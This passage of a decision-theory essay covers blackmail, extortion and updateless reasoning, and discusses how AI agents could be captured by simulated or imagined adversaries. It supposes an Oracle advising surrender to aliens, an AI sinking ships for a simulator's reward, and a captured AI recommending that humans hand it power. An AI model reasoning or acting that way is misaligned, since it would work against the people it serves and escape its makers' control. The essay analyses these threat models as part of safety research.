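EDT agents are vulnerable to a scheme in which nobody threatens any harm. It is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of the two", and Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use it as their main case against EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

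- the rumour is false and she will pay
- the rumour is true and she will not pay

The predictor explains this rule in the letter and asks for the money.

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, and that if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot remove any termites that are already there. An FDT agent also refuses, because its decision procedure influences whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether there are termites.

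In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, a trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. An AI that refuses to pay loses an average of $0.6 million, which is 0.4% of $150 million. An AI that pays, as EDT recommends, gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and still bears the full loss when there is one, so it loses an average of $100.2 million.

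These examples assume a perfect predictor, but an inaccurate one can also extort an EDT agent if the demand is small relative to the possible loss. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is right only 60% of the time. A homeowner who has received the letter should put the chance of termites at about 0.7% if she pays and 1.5% if she refuses. An EDT agent would value that difference at about $8,000, so it would pay the $1,000. The trading AI is harder to exploit because the demand is two thirds of the possible loss. It would pay only if the predictor were right at least about 99.8% of the time.

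Defenders of EDT often say that an agent who knows its own inclinations learns nothing new from its choice, and so will not act just to get good news. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays. The agent could avoid this by committing to refuse before any letter arrives, and it would want to, because at that point it can see that payers lose more on average than refusers. Without that commitment, it pays because it updates on the letter.

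Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT recommends a policy of managing the news. But they think Lewis was wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, where FDT agents make the same choice as EDT agents. XOR blackmail avoids this problem because CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. Because they agree, though, the case gives us no guidance on whether to refuse Alice, who really can destroy Bob's money.

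### When a policy of refusing pays off

An FDT agent in Bob's position chooses the policy that would leave it better off, given that Alice may have forecast that policy. If she forecasts perfectly and threatens only people who will pay, a payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses nothing. The FDT agent therefore adopts a policy of refusing, so Alice never threatens it.

The answer can change if Alice makes mistakes. Suppose her forecasts are right 99% of the time and she always carries out her threats. An agent that would pay receives a threat 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. One that would refuse receives a threat by mistake 1% of the time and loses $100 on average, so refusing is still better. At 90% accuracy, the average loss is $900 for paying and $1,000 for refusing, so an FDT agent should pay. Refusing is better only if Alice is right more than about 91% of the time.

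Some threateners don't predict whether their targets will pay. If Alice threatened everyone and always pressed the button on people who refused, paying would lose $1,000 and refusing would lose $10,000. An FDT agent that knew this would pay, since its policy wouldn't affect whether Alice threatened it. FDT therefore protects an agent only from threateners who respond to its policy.

Threateners then have a reason to stop responding to what the victim would do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might see that the victim is certain to refuse and that a threat would gain nothing. It seems just as plausible that the threatener first binds itself to carry out the threat, and that the victim sees this and gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution, so it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides would help threateners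 or their victims.

An FDT agent also has to know which kind of threatener it faces. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula assumes the agent already has a map of everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure. Nobody knows how to build such a map from observation, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Bob's map would have to show whether Alice examined his code, relied on statistics about similar people, or threatened him without making any forecast. If he wrongly concludes that her threat depends on his policy, he will refuse and lose everything.

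The problem may be worse for AI systems than for people. Someone who does not know exactly how they make decisions can ask what would happen if they were the sort of person who refuses, and that describes a possible person. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek points out that an agent certain of its own code may instead have to reason from a mathematical impossibility, which is a familiar difficulty for FDT. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks there are ways to make sense of such reasoning but that it remains an open question which is best.

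### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Schwarz thinks refusing can be irrational even if it is a good policy. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he imagines someone with a secret that would ruin them, who can buy a blackmailer's silence with one payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but sometimes makes mistakes. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmail. According to Schwarz, an FDT agent would refuse because agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He calls this insane, because the blackmail has already happened.

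Schwarz's objection may fail with the numbers in this example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a refuser does better than a payer only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. A blackmailer who was right 99.9% of the time would cost a refuser $1,000 on average and a payer about $1, so an FDT agent would pay. But the objection would apply if Schwarz made the blackmailer more accurate or increased the payment demanded. In Alice's case with 99% accuracy, an FDT agent that received a threat would refuse and lose $10,000 when it could have lost $1,000.

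One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that if the predictor is perfect, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, so the disaster is impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant a fallible predictor. He accepts that purely selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime than purely selfish CDT agents. But he thinks it is fairer to judge a theory by how well its followers do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. Refusing looks very bad on that test because it leaves out the threats that refusers never received. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

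He also argues that FDT is not needed to deter blackmailers, because a designer could build a CDT agent that hates giving in. If Bob would feel as bad about submitting as about losing $9,001, paying would be as bad for him as losing $10,001, and he would refuse even if he were sure that Alice would press the button. However, he would give in to a threat to something more valuable, unless the designer made his aversion stronger. An agent with a very strong aversion would also refuse threateners whom refusals never deter, and it would lose everything to them.

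A CDT agent without pride will refuse to give in to a threat if enough future threateners are watching. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares reading another agent's decision procedure to judging the agent by its reputation. A CDT agent can protect its reputation because giving in today causes more threats tomorrow, but it ignores the effect of its disposition on a threatener who has already read its code. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of terrorists who demand $1 million for a captured journalist. The major Western powers signed a commitment through the G8 not to pay such ransoms, but according to the essay only the United States and Britain have kept to it. The essay defends refusal for its consequences rather than on principle, since paying would strengthen the terrorists and encourage other groups.

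### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that refuses threats but accepts good offers has to be able to tell them apart. This is difficult because the agent's choice can be the same in both cases. Suppose that Bob's land will flood, at a cost of $10,000, unless he pays Alice $1,000. If the dam protecting his land needs maintenance and Alice is offering to do it, Bob should probably accept. If the dam is sound and Alice is threatening to break it, she is extorting him.

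*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes threats from offers by comparing each outcome with a default, meaning what would have happened without the demand. One possible default is what the other party would do if it simply pursued its own interests. Alice would not maintain Bob's dam for nothing, so her offer to maintain it for payment improves on the default. She would not spend money to break it either, so her threat to break it makes him worse off than the default.

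This test sometimes gives odd results. The essay points out that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency counts as extortion of anyone who is completely selfish, because they would do nothing by default. Yet most people benefit from the law and consider it legitimate. The essay suggests that people condemn extortion mainly because it makes most of them worse off, and tolerate retaliation because it can deter others from behaving badly.

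The stubborn responder in the ultimatum game, who rejects anything less than $9.99 out of $10, is also hard to classify. Refusing an offer costs both players money, as pressing Alice's button does. But a responder who rejects anything less than $5 makes the same kind of demand and leaves the proposer a fair share. An agent that treats every costly refusal as extortion could never settle with someone who insists on an even split, but one that treats none of them as extortion will give up nearly everything to someone who demands $9.99.

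Both mistakes could be disastrous for a powerful AI. It might reject a peace settlement because it mistook the other side's terms for blackmail, or it might pay for protection from a danger that the seller had created. A threatener who knew how the AI told threats from offers would have a reason to word threats as offers.

### Threats between AI systems

AI agents could make threats more credible. A person can back out of a threat that would hurt them to carry out, but a program can execute it automatically when some condition holds. The condition can be complicated, so threateners could demand things that would be hard for a person to check and enforce. Automatic execution would also help a criminal who locks a victim's files, since victims are more willing to pay if they are confident of getting their data back.

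An automatic threat can also go off by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters attackers because nobody can easily call it off, but this also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Keeping a human in control reduces the risk of a mistake but may make the threat less believable, which gives whoever makes the threat a reason to remove the human.

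Victims can automate their responses too. An AI that is reliably bound to refuse would deter any threatener who checks for this, including one who would expect a human to panic and give in. But if both sides bind themselves without knowing what the other has done, the threatener will carry out the threat and the victim will still refuse.

Other defences work whatever decision theory the victim follows. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in retaliation, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, so the threat is worth making only if she is more than 71% sure that he will pay, up from 33%. Criminal law has a similar effect because it punishes extortionists. Developers can also try to redirect threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*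 (2026) gives language-model agents an added goal to draw threats away from what they care about.

### Paying everyone or refusing the wrong threat

An agent that always pays can lose nearly everything without anyone carrying out a threat. If Alice knows that Bob will pay whenever it is cheaper than losing $10,000, she can demand $9,999 instead of $1,000. If Bob is known for paying, others will threaten him too. Several could do so at once, and he might not have enough to pay them all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* doubts that such competing threats would work well, since a victim facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

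An agent that always refuses may go years without receiving a threat, then lose everything to someone who could not predict its refusal or did not care. In Alice's original demand, the threatened harm is as bad as ten payments, so refusing loses less than paying only if it prevents more than ten demands for every threat carried out. If the harm were a million times the payment, refusing would have to prevent more than a million.

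This comparison favours paying when the harm is enormous and the demand is small, but threateners can demand more from someone who is known to pay. A payment transfers resources from one agent to another, while carrying out a threat destroys them and may kill people or cause great suffering. An AI that cared about those people might reasonably pay a ransom that a purely selfish agent would refuse, and anyone who knew how much it cared could demand more.

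## Could a simulated or merely imagined adversary extort an agent?

Bob could see Alice's button, but some researchers worry about an adversary that the victim never meets and that may be in another universe or not exist at all. Such an adversary could influence an agent that thinks it might be in a simulation, a world that someone else is running on a computer. If the agent expects the simulator to reward it for some act, or punish it for refusing, it may perform that act even when its world is real.

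Suppose an AI runs a fleet of cargo ships. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the ships are simulated and that the simulator will reward it for sinking them. Sinking real ships costs the AI 1 unit of utility, while sinking simulated ones costs nothing and brings a reward of R. Leaving the ships alone is worth 0 either way, and sinking them has an expected value of 0.01 × R − 0.99, which is positive whenever R is above 99. An equally large punishment for refusing would work as well. In general, if the AI's credence (its degree of belief) in the simulation is p, the reward has to be more than (1 − p)/p times the real cost of the act. At a credence of one in a million, that is almost a million times the cost.

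The simulator does not have to send a demand, because the AI works out who might be simulating it and what they want. The simulator runs the simulations because it cares what happens in the AI's universe but cannot reach it. A real AI that cannot tell itself apart from simulated ones will choose as they do, so a real fleet will sink. The simulator needs resources only for the computing and the rewards, and it would do even better if the AI believed all this and there was no simulation.

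According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "anthropic capture" and discussed it as a way for people to control an AI. It would work best on an AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy, since a simulator could then easily provide the reward.

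### Where the credence comes from

A simulator with a large computer could make many copies of an important moment for every time it really happens. Suppose the AI is 1% confident that a simulator has made a million copies of its situation. The AI might reason that it is almost certainly a copy if this simulator exists, so the probability that it is a copy is about 1%. Or it might give extra weight to possibilities that contain more agents in its position. The copies then outweigh the real AI by 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to 1, and a reward worth one ten-thousandth of the fleet would be enough to sway it. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

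Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a superintelligent Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Humanity must either go to war with its alien neighbours or accept their territorial demands, and asks the Oracle which choice the president will approve of ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, the answer is war. But the Oracle thinks it is probably in a low-compute simulation that contains only itself and its observations. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common than human values among possible simulators. It concludes that the simulators will show it a satisfied president if it recommends accepting the demands, so it recommends accepting them.

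This Oracle has no goals, and no one has offered it a reward. It goes wrong only because it predicts its own future observations, which it thinks a simulator controls. The humans have good reason to disagree with it. When a poor farmer on the border protests that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to fool an Oracle, the Oracle answers that the farmer does not exist. An AI and the people relying on it could therefore share all their evidence and still assign very different probabilities.

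### A prior with adversaries inside it

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this problem might be built into an idealised prior. The Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, covers every possible sequence of observations. It gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{T \text{ prints } x} 2^{-\ell(T)},$$

where $T$ ranges over computer programs and $\ell(T)$ is a program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the prior favours simple explanations. To predict its next observation, an agent compares the total weights of the programs that have matched everything so far and differ on what comes next.

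Running time does not affect a program's weight in the Solomonoff prior. This matters because, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains, the shortest program that reproduces an AI's camera feed might run another universe with very simple laws, in which a civilisation evolves and simulates ours, rather than describe the camera and its surroundings. That civilisation could output accurate data until an important decision depended on the next prediction, and then output whatever would lead to the decision it wanted.

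Xu estimates that such a program could be very short. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, might take about 16 bytes, including a starting pattern and a rule for reading out the results. Xu guesses that singling out an important decision made with this prior takes at least a million bytes. The civilisation can also concentrate on the universes where its predictions would bring it influence, perhaps one universe in a million or a billion. Xu counts this as a millionfold to billionfold advantage, equivalent to shortening the program by 20 to 30 bits. All these numbers are rough guesses.

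Several people have questioned whether the civilisation could do this. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic argues that the civilisation could not know which events in its universe the program reads out, and could only guess. Christiano replies that it could ignore the events nobody can control and write its message into many of the others. The message also only has to be more likely to be read out than a camera on Earth, which is itself an unlikely thing for a program to read out.

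The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly. A civilisation inside a program therefore cannot simulate anyone who uses the exact prior, and can at best simulate someone who uses an approximation. If the approximation also runs a copy of the civilisation's own universe, the copy will lag behind the original, and the crucial output may have come from the civilisation's own distant past. A commenter answers that steering a process can take much less computation than running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of the government.

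The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy thinks the attack does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. In a story in Kosoy's review of Xu's post, wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid, and concludes that the best explanation is that simulators chose its viewpoint to influence it. Kosoy names three conditions for such an attack: the AI favours simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions instead of about a world that contains it, and it can reason well about what kinds of civilisation exist. Any powerful agent will meet the first condition, and relying on an AI to fail the third would be dangerous, so the second is the one for designers to remove.

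Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to agree that the second condition is a weakness. An agent with the Solomonoff prior does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it observes, so a simulator who singled it out can seem a good explanation for its observations. But Wyeth lists many requirements for the attack. The attacker's universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they cannot visit, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. The AI must also be able to reason about them. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and is unsure whether the question matters for real systems.

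### Roko's basilisk

The best-known version of the idea dates from 2010, when a user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that punishes people, perhaps by tormenting simulations of them, if they knew it might exist and did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made it famous. The idea is called Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature whose glance kills, because only people who have heard of the threat are supposed to be in danger.

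Most people who study the subject reject the argument. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing anyone would use up resources and could not make it exist sooner. It would have a reason to punish people only if their choices had depended on whether it would actually do so, and nobody can model a future superintelligence well enough for that. It would do best if people feared punishment but it never punished anyone. People also cannot know what it would want from them, since many different AIs might be built, and helping one could mean obstructing another. Finally, nobody gains by making such threats if people ignore them.

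The argument about modelling applies more strongly to people than to a very capable AI. A person's idea of a superintelligence is too crude to be linked to the real one's choices, but an AI that could estimate the distribution of civilisations across many universes might have a model accurate enough for such a link.

### Five replies and what they assume

Simulators that want different things may not cancel out each other's influence, though many people's first response is that they would. Suppose the shipping AI also thinks there is a 0.9% chance of a simulator that would punish it just as heavily for sinking the ships. Because the two chances differ by only 0.1%, the reward now has to be more than 981 times the real cost, which is ten times as much as before but still finite. The influences cancel completely only if the AI's prior makes simulators equally likely to want an act and to oppose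 it. Matolcsi's Oracle has no such prior, because it thinks that human values are unusual. Xu argues that because the Solomonoff prior penalises complexity so steeply, a single very simple universe might outweigh all the others. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations with different aims could each attempt extortion with a probability of 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the prize on average.

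The computing power that simulation takes may also put simulators off. They would have to model other universes in enough detail to know which decisions to influence, and they could use that computing power for something they value. But simulating an AI and its inputs takes far less computing than simulating a planet, and the simulators might gain everything that the AI's civilisation ever controls. The computing required would protect the AI only if its prior gave less weight to hypotheses that take a lot of computing, as the "speed prior" does. Xu mentions an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs might still be dangerous, because one way to be fast is to search for another program and run that. Xu also suggests letting precise historical details determine which version of the Solomonoff prior the AI uses, so that simulators would have to reproduce that history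 to predict it.

An AI could avoid the problem by not thinking about such simulators. Arbital's entry *Probable environment hacking* recommends this for any AI that is not fully autonomous, on the grounds that the harm comes from the AI's own model of a distant superintelligence. But an AI that refused to model its rivals could do badly in ordinary bargaining. The advice also assumes that the AI arrives at the idea of a simulator through deliberate reasoning. If its prior already gives the idea weight, the AI would have to distrust its own predictions and somehow decide which to discard. A commenter on Kosoy's review suggests that an AI could stop and ask its supervisors whenever such reasoning conflicted with its ordinary goals. Kosoy replies that an AI that stops at every small conflict will never act. If it tolerates small conflicts, the simulation hypotheses will dominate its decisions,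 because to an AI of this kind they look astronomically more likely than the truth.

Limiting the stakes helps if the credence is low. If nothing can be worth more than 50 times the fleet to the AI, it keeps the ships at a credence of 1%, but it could still sink them at any credence above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Matolcsi prefers to weight each possibility by how much depends on the choice. In the real world, the border with the aliens might determine the future of a large part of the universe, while in a simulation that takes little compute it determines very little. Matolcsi, who thinks it likely that the post's author was in a simulation while writing it, still recommends betting as if the world is real. This can work even at a high credence, but only if the agent cares about the total amount of good it does and its prior puts most of what it can affect in the real world. It doesn't protect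 an agent that only wants a high reward signal, since a simulator can supply one with very few resources. It doesn't protect the Oracle either, because its makers asked it for probabilities.

Weighting by importance is also difficult for an AI that is still learning what is important. Arbital gives the example of an AI designed to find out who is typing its instructions and do what they want. If it concludes that a simulator is the most likely cause of the keystrokes, it will follow its design and try to do what the simulator wants, instead of helping the people it was built to serve.

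An updateless agent might ignore the threat. If its policy is to refuse, a simulator that foresees this has no reason to simulate it. As a commenter on Wyeth's post points out, the agent can then be fairly confident that it isn't in an extortionist's simulation. A CDT agent cannot reason this way, because it treats its chance of being a copy as fixed. As with Alice, refusing works only on adversaries who respond to the policy, so the agent's prior has to give little weight to simulators who would reward and punish it whatever its policy. Another commenter objects that an agent gets its picture of the situation from its prior before it can apply any decision theory. If the prior is captured, the agent may see no threat to refuse and just predict that every option except one ends in disaster.

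### Why a captured agent might not notice

Capture may not be a mistake for an AI that really is in a simulation, since it may do well by pleasing the simulator. Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host*, suggests that humility may be appropriate towards whatever powers dominate the cosmos, which might include simulators. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes deliberately giving AI systems a belief in simulators, by analogy with research on psychopathic people who behave better when they believe they are constantly monitored. But an AI that obeys one imagined simulator might later decide that another is more likely, and its makers would have no control over that change.

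If the AI's world is real, its loss is real and the reward never comes. The AI may not take the missing reward as a sign of error. The Oracle expects the president's verdict ten years after the decision, when the territory is already gone. Wei Dai argues that simulators could intervene in one simulation, shut it down, and start again from a copy saved before they interfered. There would then always be many simulated agents that had never seen anything odd, so a long uneventful history would be weak evidence that the world was real. Wyeth thinks an agent would eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation, but that fear of simulators might influence it for many years first.

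More data would help only up to a point. Another reviewer of Xu's post notes that, given enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so a dishonest program that keeps making errors eventually loses its influence. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and the guarantee does not hold when the agent's own actions affect what it sees. Even a limit on the total number of errors would not rule out a single error that gives away a planet.

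*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a more general result about AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using a universal prior. For any policy that a computer could follow, there is a "dogmatic" universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects a reasonable reward from it. Under this prior, AIXI believes that any deviation would lead to the worst possible outcome forever, so it never deviates and never finds out that the belief is false. Adding a drive to explore can reduce this bias.

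A captured AI could be in the same position with far more at stake. Matolcsi suggests that all possible simulators would want humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and does it. An AI that believed in them could sincerely recommend this. Once it had control, it could treat the absence of punishment as proof that it had been right to obey.

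## When does committing early become the mistake?

An updateless agent can resist blackmail because it keeps to the plan that looked best before the threat arrived, and the blackmailer can foresee this. But if the plan rested on false beliefs, the agent may keep to it even after seeing the evidence against those beliefs.

### Why an agent would want to be updateless

Parfit's hitchhiker gives a rough measure of what committing early is worth. The hitchhiker gets a lift worth $1,000,000 only if the driver believes it will pay $1,000 in the city. An agent that would pay gets the lift 99% of the time, so it loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent that would not pay gets the lift only when the driver makes a mistake, 1% of the time, so it loses $990,000 on average.

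Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, did not think gains like this make the later act rational. He describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the whole family either way, because they could identify his car. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit holds that taking the drug is rational but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. On this view, the hitchhiker should make itself an agent that pays, if it can, even though paying will be irrational when the time comes.

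Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. Binding yourself takes foresight and sometimes resources, and an agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act needs neither. They also point out that the hitchhiker case and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem have the same structure, since in both a predictor hands over something worth $1,000,000 only to agents that will give up $1,000 afterwards. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, so Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions about either case.

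Their other argument concerns information. An EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because if it saw that the box was full it would take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence ordinarily cannot make a rational agent expect to do worse. But *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem requires the state of the world to be independent of what the agent does, and a predictor breaks that condition. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold because seeing the money doesn't change what it does.

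Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for choosing a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. An agent that chooses policies can choose to react to each observation as an ordinary agent would, and it can also choose some policies that an ordinary agent could not follow. It therefore never does worse than the ordinary agent, as long as the probabilities it used to compare the policies were right.

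Updatelessness can be combined with CDT or EDT as well as FDT. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a separate choice, which gives six theories instead of three. Agents that follow updateless CDT or updateless EDT take one box in Newcomb's problem, but an updateless CDT agent still defects against its own copy.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a harder case. Omega, a predictor that is never wrong and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had no warning and will never meet Omega again.

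Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs $100, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. An updateless agent pays, because it still weighs both outcomes by their probabilities before the toss.

Some people find paying absurd. A commenter on Nesov's post described a more familiar version of the problem. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each, and a neighbour buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought they would owe him the money, while others attributed that intuition to the value of staying on good terms with a neighbour.

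In a symmetrical variant, you no longer seem to be paying for something that never happened. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent with a policy of paying ends up $9,900 richer either way, and one that always refuses gets nothing.

### When Omega may be a swindler

The figure of $4,950 assumes that the offer is genuine. Anyone can claim to be Omega, say that the coin landed tails, and ask for $100. Let r be the probability that the agent is dealing with a real Omega, and suppose that everyone else who makes the offer is a swindler who never pays out. A policy of paying is then worth

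$$r \times \$4{,}950 - (1 - r) \times \$100,$$

which is positive only if r is above about 2%.

Suppose the agent settled on its policy when it estimated r at 5%. It would expect to gain 0.05 × $4,950 − 0.95 × $100 = $152.50 per encounter. If r is actually 0.5%, it loses about $75 per encounter on average. Over a thousand encounters, it would pay out about $99,500 and collect about $25,000.

The 2% depends on the size of the prize relative to the payment. With a payment of c and a prize of P, the break-even probability is 2c/(P + c), so if the prize is a million times the payment, a chance of two in a million is enough. A swindler can therefore make up for being implausible by describing a bigger prize, which he never has to pay because he always says the coin landed the wrong way. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined an Omega that would have explained how to build a friendly superintelligence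 if the coin had landed heads, and now wants the listener to murder 15 people. Another replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met such an Omega.

Another commenter invented "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega and nothing to those who would pay. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Nesov replied that the agent commits to paying only in the exact situation described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. This is a good answer for an agent that can recognise the situation, but a competent swindler will imitate that situation.

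The agent could tell from its losses that its 5% estimate is too high. At 5%, it should expect about 25 prizes in a thousand encounters, but it gets two or three. An ordinary agent would lower its estimate and stop paying. An updateless agent can also stop if its prior allowed for the estimate to be wrong, because the best plan in advance would then have been to pay at first and stop if too few prizes came. It keeps paying if its prior treated the 5% as certain, or if it bound itself to pay whatever happened.

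### Why an updateless agent may not learn

Defenders of updatelessness say that an updateless agent still learns. It takes in all the news it can and responds as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never has a reason to avoid a fact. Critics accept this but object that the agent's prior determines which facts its later choices may depend on, and does so before the agent knows much.

The game of Chicken shows how the decision could go wrong. Two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A driver who would swerve on learning that the other is bound to go straight has handed the other a way to win. Working out what the other driver will probably do can have the same effect as seeing it. So a driver with only a vague picture of its opponent may conclude that even thinking about the opponent is dangerous, and bind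 itself to go straight after three seconds of reflection. Critics call this a trapped prior. The agent goes on acting on its early beliefs because, judged by those beliefs, learning more looks harmful. (If both drivers reason this way, they crash.)

An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that choice depends on the facts, an opponent can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is back to following its prior. It also doesn't help that a superintelligence would be cleverer than the people who worry about this. Greater capability makes some tasks easier, but it doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself at Go, and bargaining with other superintelligences may be similar.

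The difficulty extends to mathematics. Omega could replace the coin with a distant digit of pi that the agent has not calculated, and an agent that expected this offer would have a reason never to calculate the digit. One proposed compromise, roughly the position of a commenter on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), is to learn freely from calculation while staying updateless about observations. But agents may not all draw the line between calculating and observing in the same place, and opponents would still have a way to influence an agent that learns freely from calculation.

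Demski, whose Dutch book against CDT appeared earlier, supports a form of updatelessness but thinks the classic version, updateless decision theory (UDT), has a serious fault. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives the coin even odds, so each payment looks as good as the first. By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000, and it will keep paying forever.

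Demski's second example, Lizard World, is more worrying. An agent's prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in a world of lizards who richly reward any agent whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth and is sure of it, but it still refuses Omega's offers, because refusing is part of the policy the lizards would have rewarded. The AI that sank its ships for a simulator was unsure whether its world was real, whereas this agent knows where it is and no further evidence could change what it does.

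A commenter on Demski's post objected that any agent can have a bad prior. An ordinary agent might refuse to eat apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski agreed, but replied that updateless agents face Lizard World on top of this problem and have fewer ways to deal with it. Such cases are hard to avoid because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior will contain some strange worlds.

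One remedy is a rule that Demski calls Eventual Learning. The agent judges its plans by an out-of-date version of its beliefs, and that version moves forward over time, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. It would pay the weekly Omega for a while and then stop. Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires this. An imagined opponent in the essay objects that an agent with this rule would want to modify itself to stop updating, and Demski replies that nobody had proved that even fully updateless agents would keep their own rule. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched some basic results of that kind in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

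Demski's main reply is that the opponent takes the prior for granted. Suppose designers want an AI to use humanity's own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. According to one candidate, giving equal weight to both would lead to catastrophe. The designers would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and drop the other, rather than follow the average of the two forever. Nobody today can write down the prior they would endorse, so anyone who builds an updateless agent is in the same position.

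Demski also suggests treating the two sides of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. One standard way to split gains is to maximise the product of what the two parties end up with. Paying twice leaves the losing side with $300 and the winning side with $20,500, which gives the largest product. So the agent pays only twice, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would hand over all $500.

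A critic in the comments doubted that any such scheme could separate safe updates from unsafe ones, since another agent might punish the very updates the scheme allows. Demski answered that paying some of the time captures some of the benefit without sacrificing too much on the losing side. The critic did not dispute this, but said the agent still has to choose between learning and keeping its commitment each time Omega comes. Both agree that some assumption about the world has to settle which updates are safe, but they disagree about whether general theory can supply that assumption or whether it must come from knowledge of the particular world the agent lives in.

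### Revising the plan when something new turns up

The agents in these examples knew what the possibilities were, but an early AI might bind itself before it has thought of some important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), using a version of Chicken in which the other driver is a perfect predictor who moves first. The agent scores 0 if the predictor swerves, −1 if the predictor goes straight and the agent swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that the agent would never swerve, and otherwise goes straight. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight.

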